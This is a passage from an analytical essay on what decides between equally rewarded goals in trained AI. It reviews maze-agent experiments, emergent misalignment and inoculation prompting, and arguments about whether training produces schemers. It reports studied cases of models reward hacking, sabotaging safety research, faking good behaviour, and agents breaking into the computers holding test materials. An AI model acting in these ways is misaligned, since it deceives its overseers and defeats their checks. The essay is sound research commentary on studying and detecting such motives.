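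Yudkowsky and Soares say that today's models are in practice learning to earn approval rather than to do what is good for people, and they cite chatbots that flatter users excessively. But they also say that training often rewarded flattery. Where it did, flattery received more reward than honest help. Those cases show that reward shapes behaviour, but they provide little evidence about which policy emerges when two are rewarded equally.

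To find out only which policy a finished model has learned, a developer can show it errors discovered late and see what it tells the user. The test works only if the model cannot detect it, because a pleaser that detected an accountant watching would point out the error too. A second kind of pleaser, which outputs whatever will satisfy the accountant, scores as high with her as the helper does as long as she catches every mistake. To tell those two apart, the developer needs returns with errors the accountant misses and a score that does not depend on her opinion, such as one based on whether the tax office later finds the mistake.

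## What decides between equally rewarded goals in trained systems

Tests on a finished system can show which of several equally rewarded policies it has, but not why training produced that one. To find out why, researchers can repeat the whole training process with one thing changed and compare the results, as they have done with small maze-solving networks and large language models.

### Red objects, crosses or red crosses

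In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) created ties between equally rewarded goals, like the one in CoinRun, and varied their agents' training histories. Each agent sees an 8-by-8 maze as a small colour picture and moves one square at a time. It earns 1 point for reaching the object in the maze and loses 0.1 points for every other move. If the object is always a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it heads for red objects, for crosses, only for red crosses or for any object at all.

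The training objects were black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This produced 96 agents trained in two stages, which with the original 12 made 108. For the tests, they put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

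An agent "prefers" an object here if it reaches that object more often than the other. Since these agents had trained in mazes with a single object, the reward had not required their preferences to be consistent. An agent could have chosen crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. To check for this, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If V_A and V_B are the scores of two objects, the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

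1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

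The agents therefore had fairly stable policies in situations that training had not covered. The result is weaker evidence about their goals, because an agent drawn to redness by one fixed amount and to crosses by another would pass the test even if nothing inside it represented an object as something to reach.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature and black had the weakest. The maze walls are also black, which probably makes blackness a poor guide to where the object is.

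Agents often retained what they had learned in the first stage of training after the second. One agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end, although the second stage contained neither. Agents trained on more colours and shapes also pursued more kinds of object in the tests.

When the two training objects had a feature in common, the order of the stages made a large difference. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued redness more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. It already went to red objects, so it had little left to learn from the new shape. Similarly, if relief-seeking spreads through a population first, it removes the advantage of concern for the child. When the two objects had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect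 of order.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict each agent's preferences without looking at the agent, using only its training history. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers. It has four steps:

1. Describe an object by a list φ with ten entries, one for each colour and shape. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the rest are 0. The object's value to the agent is v = φ·(Sw), where w is the list of hidden numbers. S is a grid of weights that determines how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects the others.
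2. Turn values into behaviour. If there is one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = e^v / (1 + e^v). If there are two, it reaches A first with probability e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
3. Simulate training. Start every entry of w at the same value, then change w in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases J = P + τ·h(P). The first term is the chance of success. The second, with h(P) = −P·log P − (1 − P)·log(1 − P), is largest when P is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming certain of success.
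4. For a second stage of training, repeat the third step with the new object, starting from the w that the first stage produced.

In a maze with one object, J changes with v at the rate (1 − τ·v)·P·(1 − P). The rate is positive while v is below 1/τ and zero at 1/τ, so training raises v, the object's value, to 1/τ and no further. The earlier findings follow from this limit.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1/τ is 2, every feature starts at 0 and gains value equally fast, and training on one feature does not affect the others. An agent trained on a red cross ends up valuing red and cross at 1 each. If the agent was first trained on a red diamond, it already values red at 1 when training on the red cross begins. The red cross is therefore already worth 1, so training adds only one more point, split equally between red and cross.

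| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The diamond keeps its value in the second row because nothing in the second stage reduces it. If the agent trains on a blue diamond and a red cross instead, all four features end at 1 in either order. This fits the finding that order has no strong effect when the objects share no features.

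In the real model, features gain value at different rates. Brown and Young estimated S, τ and the starting value from the agents' choices, using 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. On the scale of learning strength, cross scores 8.9, plus and ring 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. If all the hidden numbers start at zero, then by these estimates the cross shape supplies about two-thirds of a red cross's value, while redness supplies more than half of a red diamond's. This matches the preferences of the two agents that trained on those objects.

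Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions. In the table, "error" measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, so zero would be perfect. The third column gives the error on two-stage agents when the model's settings come only from single-stage agents.

| Version | Error, all agents | Error, two-stage agents | More frequent choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
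| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome equal odds | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The percentages include the model's predictions of how often an agent reaches neither object. When Brown and Young left out those failures and rescaled the other outcomes, the full model predicted the more frequent choice 79.0 per cent of the time, and the version that ignores order did so 78.6 per cent of the time. To predict what an agent will pursue, it is therefore much more important to know everything it trained on than to know the order. Order has large effects on some agents that trained on two similar objects, but these effects account for little of the variation across all agents.

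The experiment used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how often a different random start would have produced different preferences.

### Easy features and stable solutions

The maze agents' attraction to crosses is an example of a wider pattern. According to earlier work that Brown and Young review, neural networks often rely on shortcuts and accidental correlations because these are easier to learn than a rule that works everywhere. Easily learned features can also dominate the changes to a network's parameters and so suppress the learning of others. Training for much longer may sometimes overcome this.

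People often call this tendency simplicity bias, but the features a network learns easily don't always have short descriptions. "Red" is at least as simple as "cross", and the maze images have a whole colour channel for it. The agents still learned more from crosses, probably because they use convolutional networks, which tend to sort images by shape. As with motives in animals, how simply a goal can be described is a poor guide to whether training will produce it.

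Language models raise a similar question on a larger scale. Developers often fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on a narrow set of examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley's group fine-tuned models on programming tasks whose example answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The models then gave hostile, deceptive or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

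Fine-tuning of this kind trains a model to imitate example answers by making them more probable. The loss measures how improbable they still are. But the same problem arises as with a tie in reward. A model can fit the examples by learning to write flawed code or by learning to be a bad assistant in general, and the two differ only outside the examples.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues investigated in 2025 why models tend to learn the broad lesson rather than the narrow one, even though every example is about code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites their work as evidence that the effect occurs across model families, sizes and methods of fine-tuning. It occurs even when training can change the model only through a single rank-1 adapter, a very small set of added parameters, so a model can become broadly misaligned without extensive changes.

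*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites Turner and colleagues for a possible explanation: the broad solution is more stable, meaning that small changes to the parameters do little to spoil it. In an invented example, a narrow solution and a broad one both have a loss of 0.50, but the same small disturbance raises the loss to 0.70 for the narrow solution and only to 0.52 for the broad one. Training uses a few examples at a time, which keeps disturbing the parameters slightly, so it is more likely to settle on the broad solution even though both fit the training data equally well.

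In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) repeated one narrow fine-tuning with different learning schedules, looking for models that fit the examples just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong cases. We would expect this if the broad solution is much easier to reach, but a limited search could have missed an alternative.

Some researchers doubt that the effect is as robust as it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but this depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were equal, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also points to evidence that misalignment scores change substantially when different judges grade the same answers, and that the usual tests do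 not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The narrow and broad solutions are therefore harder to tell apart in practice than their descriptions suggest.

### Telling the model that the conduct is acceptable

A developer can change what a model learns from example answers without changing the answers. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. They repeated the training with an added instruction, "You always speak in Spanish", and removed the instruction before testing. The model then answered in English but often still used capitals.

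The researchers call the method inoculation prompting. They argue that an instruction to speak Spanish already makes Spanish answers likely, so training does little to shift the model's general habits toward Spanish. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn to use them. The maze agent that already valued red learned little about crosses for a similar reason.

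Tan and colleagues supported this explanation with an experiment on a smaller model. They first taught it that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals, then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" limited the learning of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, which was possible only because the model had already learned that Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the learning of capitals, so the method is not fully predictable.

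The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on flawed code, answers that cheat on a task, and unpopular tastes in art and music. The unpopular tastes are harmless, but fine-tuning on them also produced some misaligned answers. In all three cases, a prompt during fine-tuning that told the model it was a malicious assistant greatly reduced the broader misalignment. The models still learned the narrow habit and showed it without the prompt. Training can therefore produce the narrow habit alone, although ordinary training usually does not.

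In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four other settings. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour, without much loss of the wanted skills. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training worked better during training. This supports the explanation based on surprise, because such prompts leave less for training to change.

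In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar effect in training by reward. Their models could earn a high score on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the checks instead of solving the problems, which is known as reward hacking. As Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise the result in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and fake good behaviour. When the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in training, the models still cheated but did not become broadly misaligned. This change to the prompt was the most reliable of the remedies that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried.

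Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that cheating earned more reward than a correct solution, and trained the model five times in each condition. The models that learned to cheat were doing so almost 100 per cent of the time by the end of training. The researchers averaged ten measures of misalignment, eight from an automated audit and two from staged scenarios in which the model could harm someone for its own advantage. Models that had learned to cheat without the reassuring prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. Models that had cheated with the prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

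The same conduct, with the same reward, can therefore lead to different behaviour elsewhere. But Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues, in a separate replication, found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested.

Strictly speaking, the two kinds of training do not cover the same situations. In the formula for J(π), the prompt is part of the situation s, so a model trained with a reassuring prompt could learn to misbehave only after such prompts. Tan and colleagues found signs of this. After inoculated training on flawed code, the prompt "You write secure code" could still bring out misaligned answers on other subjects. This surprised them because the prompt describes the opposite of what the model had learned to write.

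Dubiński and colleagues studied such cases more systematically. After inoculated training, their models passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers to harmless prompts that resembled the training prompt. The problem was smaller, though still present, when the model itself wrote the training answers or when those answers included written reasoning.

Mixing good examples with bad ones also hid the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 90 per cent flawed code and 10 per cent ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1 per cent. When a prompt asked them to write their answers as code, the rates were 25.0 and 43.3 per cent. So besides the narrow and broad solutions there is a conditional one, in which a model behaves badly on any subject as long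 as the prompt resembles its training.

### Characters from pretraining

Language models begin reward training already shaped by pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a vast amount of mostly human text. After pretraining, developers turn them into assistants through further stages called post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant.

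*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why predicting text might have this effect. A writer's traits, values and style persist from one document to the next, so a model that can infer them can predict the writer's words better. The paper hypothesizes that post-training then assembles the assistant from fragments of many writers' characters, and that the assistant may acquire values from those fragments that no developer intended.

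A rough calculation shows how a character's starting probability could decide between equally good explanations of the training data. Suppose that after pretraining, a model treats a careless but well-meaning programmer as 100 times as likely a source of its answers as a malicious one, and that the malicious programmer leaves a hidden flaw ten times as often. One flawed example then reduces the odds from 100:1 to 10:1, a second makes them even, and a third makes the malicious programmer ten times as likely. If the prompt asked for flawed code, a well-meaning programmer would write it too, so the examples hardly change the odds. If both characters would produce the examples equally often, training leaves the odds unchanged, just as selection preserves the ratio between two equally fit motives. Fine-tuning need not follow these rules exactly, but the calculation shows how the starting probability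 could matter more than the number of examples.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some of the best evidence that later training reuses what pretraining supplied. It examines directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Pushing the activity along one of these directions makes the model show more of the trait. The directions formed early in pretraining, and directions taken from early versions of the model still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. The paper concludes that post-training adjusts how strongly the traits appear rather than building them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a narrower study of emotion, found that researchers could read emotional content from models' internal activity as accurately before post-training as after it.

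Zhang and colleagues found another effect of the starting point. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. This activity helped predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the fine-tuning.

A sceptic can accept all these results without accepting that training selects a character. To continue a story about a cruel person, a model needs some internal representation of cruelty. That representation survives post-training and can affect behaviour, but this does not show that ordinary training chooses among complete characters, each with its own values. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment, whereas we might expect a simple switch between characters to leave a clear one. The post that introduced *the persona selection model* also leaves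 open how much that model explains, and whether something other than the assistant character might pursue its own goals.

Jose and Stastny tested how easily a developer can change the starting point. Before reward training, they trained their model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good conduct. The model then described cheating favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 across runs.

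In a second experiment, the documents said that models that cheat prefer to answer moral questions as consequentialists, judging an act by its results. The original model did not strongly associate cheating with consequentialism. This time, learning to cheat did make the model more consequentialist. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create a new association but do not easily override one already established in pretraining, such as that between cheating and bad character. They acknowledge that they used one model and far less text than pretraining does, so a larger effort might succeed.

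Other attempts have had mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews experiments that add a stage of training on specially written text between pretraining and post-training. In some, the effects on behaviour lasted through later training by reward, while in others they faded when the model was trained to reason. Early influences can therefore persist, as the blue diamond's did on the maze agent, but they do not always.

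### Counterparts in evolution

Most of these influences resemble one of the factors that can decide between equally fit motives, although some of the matches are loose.

| In training | In evolution |
|---|---|
| Random starting parameters and random choice of examples | Chance, but with no counterpart to drift in a population, because training usually adjusts one network |
| Order of training stages | Order of events |
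| Which behaviours a system tries | Supply of mutations |
| Network design, such as one that learns shapes quickly | Developmental bias |
| Features that are easy to learn | Simplicity bias |
| Stable solutions | Loosely, outcomes that many different genetic sequences produce |
| Characters from pretraining | Loosely, brain systems that evolved earlier for other uses |
| What the prompt says about the rewarded conduct | None |

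The comparison with mutations is closest in training by reward, because a reward cannot strengthen behaviour that a system never tries. Jose and Stastny gave all their models hints about how to cheat, but the models that had also read the favourable documents began cheating sooner and more reliably. In imitation training, the examples supply the behaviour, so the system does not have to find it by trial. Mutations also arise whether or not they are useful, whereas gradient descent calculates which small change to the parameters would most improve the score.

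Framing depends on the system understanding a description of what it is doing, so it has no counterpart in natural selection. A prompt can change what a model learns from cheating because the model already associates cheating with bad character and permission with ordinary helpfulness. When a mother pulled her son from a river, natural selection could act on how many of her children survived, but describing the rescue differently could not change which of her genes were favoured.

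## What the comparison supports about the goals of AI systems

Some writers on AI safety reason from ties in reward to the conclusion that advanced AI systems will probably have goals nobody wanted. Set out in steps, the inference is:

1. Many different goals would earn a system high reward in training.
2. Few of them are the goal its developers intend.
3. Training does not select among goals that earn the same reward.

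So the system probably ends up with an unintended goal.

The first two premises are plausible for any system whose developers want something fairly specific. The third is true by definition if it means that the *reward* does not favour one tied goal over another. But the conclusion requires a stronger reading, that nothing else in training favours the intended goal either, and many other things in training influence which goal a system learns. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, learned much more from crosses than from blackness, although the reward did not favour either. The inference therefore depends on whether such influences tend to favour what developers want.

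An unintended goal can also be harmless. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) imagines a system that is meant to collect gold coins but comes to want any round gold thing. If every round gold thing it encounters is a coin, the difference never matters.

### The counting argument

The inference is most worrying when it concerns what Carlsmith calls schemers, which are systems that behave well in training because they expect this to help them, or other AI systems, gain power later. Hubinger (2022) points out in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that such a system acts in training just like one that wants what its developers want. Which of the two emerges therefore depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendencies to reach one solution over another when both fit the data.

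Hubinger illustrates this with a network trained to distinguish blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. He reports that networks always classify by colour in this test. The maze agents mostly relied on shape, so the same kind of feature does not prevail in every network and task.

Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris to compare the possible motives. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says, and he studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal follows it because he expects obedience to bring him something else. There is essentially one way to be like Jesus, there are more ways to be like Luther, and there are vastly more ways to be like Pascal, who could want anything that obedience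 might bring. Hubinger takes this as a reason to expect that training will more easily find a system like Pascal.

Carlsmith gives an argument for expecting training to produce a schemer, other things being equal. To earn high reward, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its developers specified, a close substitute for it, or reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time, since any of these could give it a reason to behave well for now. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward.

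Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but this does not show that Bob ate Chinese food last night, because he may prefer Mexican. Training might similarly favour non-schemers as a class. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so he thinks this outcome deserves substantial probability unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

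The large number of goals that could lead a model to scheme may also weaken its reason to do so, a point Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. Once a model games its training, the content of its goal no longer affects its behaviour, because a model whose goal is to make staples and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both do whatever earns reward. Further training could then replace one goal with the other without reducing reward, much as drift can replace one equally fit motive with another. The model behaves well partly to protect its goal, so if good behaviour does not protect the goal, the model has less reason to scheme.

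### Why the number of goals settles little

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply to the counting argument with a parody. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than get it right. By the same reasoning, we should expect networks to memorise their examples and learn nothing general.

Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that solve all 992 has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also solve most of the other problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet trained networks generalise to new problems.

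Networks can fail on new data even when they fit their training examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. In one of their experiments, ordinary training produced a network with 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, even though many nearby networks scored below 53 per cent.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we know of no reason to favour any. But the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side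 of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random. We can't know which is right without knowing how the line is drawn. Similarly, we can't turn a list of goals into probabilities without knowing how training reaches them.

Commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts parameters, so we should count parameter settings rather than the functions they produce. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, just as more random codes print a striped pattern than an irregular one. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise, so the parody fails.

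But counting settings does not restore the original argument. A list of goals doesn't tell us how many settings produce each one, and nobody knows enough about large networks to estimate this. Suppose 1,000 goals earn the same reward, one of them is the intended goal, and q_i measures how readily training reaches goal i. The probability of the intended goal is then

P(intended) = q_intended / (q_1 + q_2 + … + q_1000).

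If training reaches each of the 1,000 goals equally readily, the probability that it reaches the intended one is 0.1 per cent. If it reaches the intended goal 10,000 times as readily as each of the others, the probability is about 91 per cent. But if one of the unintended goals is as easy to reach as the intended one, the probability falls to about 48 per cent. Most of the remaining probability then belongs to that one unintended goal, and the other 998 together account for only about 5 per cent.

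The agents trained on CoinRun learned such a rival, which was to go right rather than to seek the coin. Going right is also a simple rule. The evidence on generalisation therefore shows that training avoids the countless bizarre rules that would also fit, but it does not show that training picks the intended rule from among the simple ones.

One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answered the paradox by claiming that friendly goals are rare on almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless we build in very specific information. The author replied that the same is true of legs. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, but legs are common because selection favoured them. An outcome can therefore be rare among the possibilities and still be likely. The comparison is weaker for goals that earn equal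 reward, because legs spread by helping animals survive. Reward can't favour either of two equally rewarded goals, so something else in training has to decide between them.

Simplicity might be what decides between equally fit goals, and defenders of the counting argument sometimes use it to argue for schemers. Because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, training can produce a schemer with a very simple one. Carlsmith doubts that this saves many parameters. An advanced model has to understand honesty, reward and its developers' wishes in any case, so a simpler goal saves only some of the extra parameters needed to make one of these concepts the model's goal. If a model had 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, 50 binary digits would be enough to label any of them. At one parameter per digit, the simplest possible goal would save at most 50 parameters out of perhaps a trillion.

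Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their case against counting arguments does not support a number that low, because removing a bad reason to expect schemers is not evidence that schemers are rare. Among other evidence, they point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when subtle cues suggest that it could escape. But Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when a prompt resembled their training, so behaviour can depend heavily on a cue even in models that are probably not scheming.

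Belrose and Pope also question whether AI systems have goals for training to select. They think a goal is just a convenient summary of behaviour, and that Fodor was wrong to suppose that a frog must have one exact target. But some differences survive this objection, as they did with the frog and the mothers. Belrose and Pope accept that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. A schemer and a sincere helper would behave differently if each had a safe chance to seize power, so even someone who thinks goals are only patterns of behaviour can still ask which one training produced.

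### The contingency argument

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different reason for pessimism in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that human kindness depended on a particular history that AI systems do not share. Besides their conjecture about empathy, they suggest that friendship grew out of a need for allies in small groups, and that friendship, romantic love and family love merged into a general goodwill. In their account, this happened because our ancestors needed these feelings before they were clever enough to manage their alliances by explicit reasoning. Cleverer creatures might have solved the same problems without becoming kind.

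Human concern for outsiders also depended on accidents of culture. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian belief in the equality of souls before God played a real part in ending most slavery, and they are not confident that people would have reached the same ideas without it. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders. They think kindness is even less likely to appear by itself in an AI, which lacks a humanlike brain for imagining someone else's pain.

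They compare an AI's motives to a robot's arm. Metal and electricity can do the same job as a living arm, so the reasons living arms need blood do not apply to a robot's. Someone who had studied only living arms might still expect it to need blood and soft skin. In the same way, we should not expect an AI to be kind merely because evolution made people kind.

The contingency argument is a persuasive warning against assuming that intelligence brings kindness. It removes one reason to expect AI systems to have good goals, but it doesn't show that they couldn't come to have them in some other way. A robot arm can lift things without blood, and an AI might similarly treat people well without anything like human empathy.

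AI systems might acquire something like kindness from human writing. A language model learns from text by people whose values already reflect this history, and the persona research suggests that later training reuses what the model learned from that text. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that predicting what kind people write is not the same as being kind, and that the model's values will form through a different process. Both points are correct, but they leave open how often that process leads to something like kindness.

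*Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an analogy with evolution and presenting no testable theory. This criticism is fair when applied to alien species. Part of the claim about AI is easier to test, because researchers can change what a model reads before reward training and see whether its behaviour in new situations changes. Jose and Stastny did this on a small scale, with mixed results.

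### What evolution selected, and what people learned

Critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training argue that humans largely kept the drives selection gave them, so human history is a poor precedent for an AI that suddenly turns against its training. They object to a common version of the analogy that treats reproduction as evolution's single goal and contraception as proof that humans abandoned it. In their view, selection never pushed steadily towards one trait. It favoured long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat, and in humans it favoured many separate drives, such as hunger, curiosity, a wish for status and love of children. People still have these drives. Modern readers can understand the motives of Homer's characters, and most people still want children.

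While a species lives in the cold, selection favours long fur, but it equally favours "long fur in the cold, short fur in the heat" and anything else that does as well in the cold. Selection always favours everything that is equivalent to the intended criterion in the current environment, and no one could have made it favour fitness instead of the particular traits that produced fitness at the time. Which of the equivalents emerges depends on factors such as complexity. Likewise, a developer who rewards helpful answers favours every goal that produces equally helpful answers in training, and which goal the system acquires depends on the same kinds of factors.

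This reply explains why humans did not end up wanting fitness itself, but the critics may still be right that the resulting change was moderate. How much a drive's effects change over time depends largely on how abstract the drive is. The blink reflex produces the same act in every century, whereas fear of death and curiosity recently led people to wipe out smallpox, which no ancestor could have attempted. So a system could keep the same drives training gave it and still do something quite new once it gained new abilities.

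Another objection is that evolution shaped adult values only indirectly, through genes, which build a brain that finds some things rewarding and learns from them. If we knew everything about a person's learning machinery and experiences, we would learn nothing more about what she values from the history of selection. Selection also couldn't have made our ancestors want to spread their genes, because none of them had the concept, so there was no variation in that desire for selection to act on. Carlsmith similarly points out that advanced models, unlike humans for most of their history, will have concepts of all the goals in question.

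On this view, a child's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than the evolution of the species, and a more encouraging one. Someone who grew up loving dogs rarely stops caring about them after becoming rich or powerful. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed a member of their family, so they want the things that were rewarding and not just the reward.

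Upbringing, like natural selection, can reward different motives equally. Praise for sharing may teach a child to care about other children or to want praise, and both motives lead to sharing while a parent is watching. Upbringing also acts on reward circuits that have already evolved, so a snake with human intelligence would probably not learn human values at a human school. AI developers have to choose what replaces those circuits, and the comparison with children doesn't show them how. But they can study upbringing while it is happening, in billions of people, whereas human values evolved once, long ago.

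### What developers can control

The most important difference between evolution and AI training is that developers can deliberately change the factors that break ties. Natural selection could not add a situation to separate two motives, but a developer who suspects that a system has learned to go right rather than to get the coin can move the coin. In the formula for J(π), the developer chooses p(s) and often the reward.

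Developers can also choose the order of training and what a prompt implies about the rewarded conduct. However, order made little difference to most maze agents, and inoculation prompting can leave misbehaviour that appears only after certain prompts. Developers can also rerun training from a saved copy with one thing changed. The closest equivalent in evolution is Lenski's freezer of ancestral bacteria, and nothing like it exists for humans.

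How useful this is depends partly on how path dependent training is. Hubinger describes two extremes. At one, similar training runs end in very different models, and he cites copies of a language model that received the same further training but generalised quite differently. At the other, nearly every run ends in the same simple solution. Networks that learn arithmetic, for example, sometimes make no sense for a long time and then settle on the exact method. The more outcomes vary from run to run, the more developers can influence them through the order of training, but the less they can learn about one model by testing another. Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that outcomes are stable, but thought both views were plausible.

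Ties between equally rewarded goals become much harder to break once a model understands that it is in training and knows what the training rewards. Before then, a model with the wrong goal will often act on it and lose reward. Afterwards, it can work out that good behaviour serves almost any goal. Carlsmith therefore sees the earlier period as an important chance to shape a model's goals. But developers may not know when that period ends, and a language model may learn about training from the text it reads before anyone starts to reward it.

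These choices help little unless developers can tell which motive resulted. Suppose they train ten models that earn equal reward, and two of them have the intended goal. If a test passes both of those and catches 90 per cent of the other eight, about 2.8 models pass on average, so a model that passes has roughly a 71 per cent chance of having the intended goal. If the other eight recognise the test and behave well in it, all ten pass and the chance is still 20 per cent, as it was before the test.

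Repeating the test does not solve the problem, because if developers keep retraining until a model passes, passing the test becomes part of what they select for. The models that pass will include any whose motives happen to produce the right answers. Developers would need a new test that had no influence on the training.

### Evidence that could tell motives apart

Investigators sometimes have to infer a system's motive from records of what it did. Suppose AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills break into the computers that hold the test materials. They might want to steal the answer keys or to find out how the scoring program works. Logs of the files they opened and the messages they exchanged can make one motive more plausible than the other, but an experiment that separates the two aims is stronger evidence. Researchers could build a simulated copy of the test, put the answer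 keys within easy reach and the details of the scoring program somewhere else, and see which the agents went for.

Researchers proposed in 2026 to study motives in this way more systematically. They argue that most work on the character of AI models only catalogues behaviour in ordinary conversations, where rival motives would produce the same behaviour. They want more evidence from experiments in which those motives would lead to different behaviour, and from the models' internal activity.

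One of their suggestions is inverse constitution learning. Some developers write a constitution for a model, a document that sets out the values and priorities it should act on. With this method, researchers would instead reconstruct the priorities a model actually follows from what it does, how it explains itself and what happens inside it. They would look especially at conflicts where a helper and a pleaser act differently, such as when a false answer would please the user. The reconstruction should then predict what the model will do in conflicts that researchers have not yet tried. If the prediction fails, they have described the motive wrongly.

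The researchers acknowledge two difficulties. Some misbehaviour reveals no stable motive, such as when a meaningless string of characters makes a model break its rules. Some motives may also have no neat description in English. For example, a model might flatter people through a mixture of seeking approval, following instructions and being unsure of the facts.

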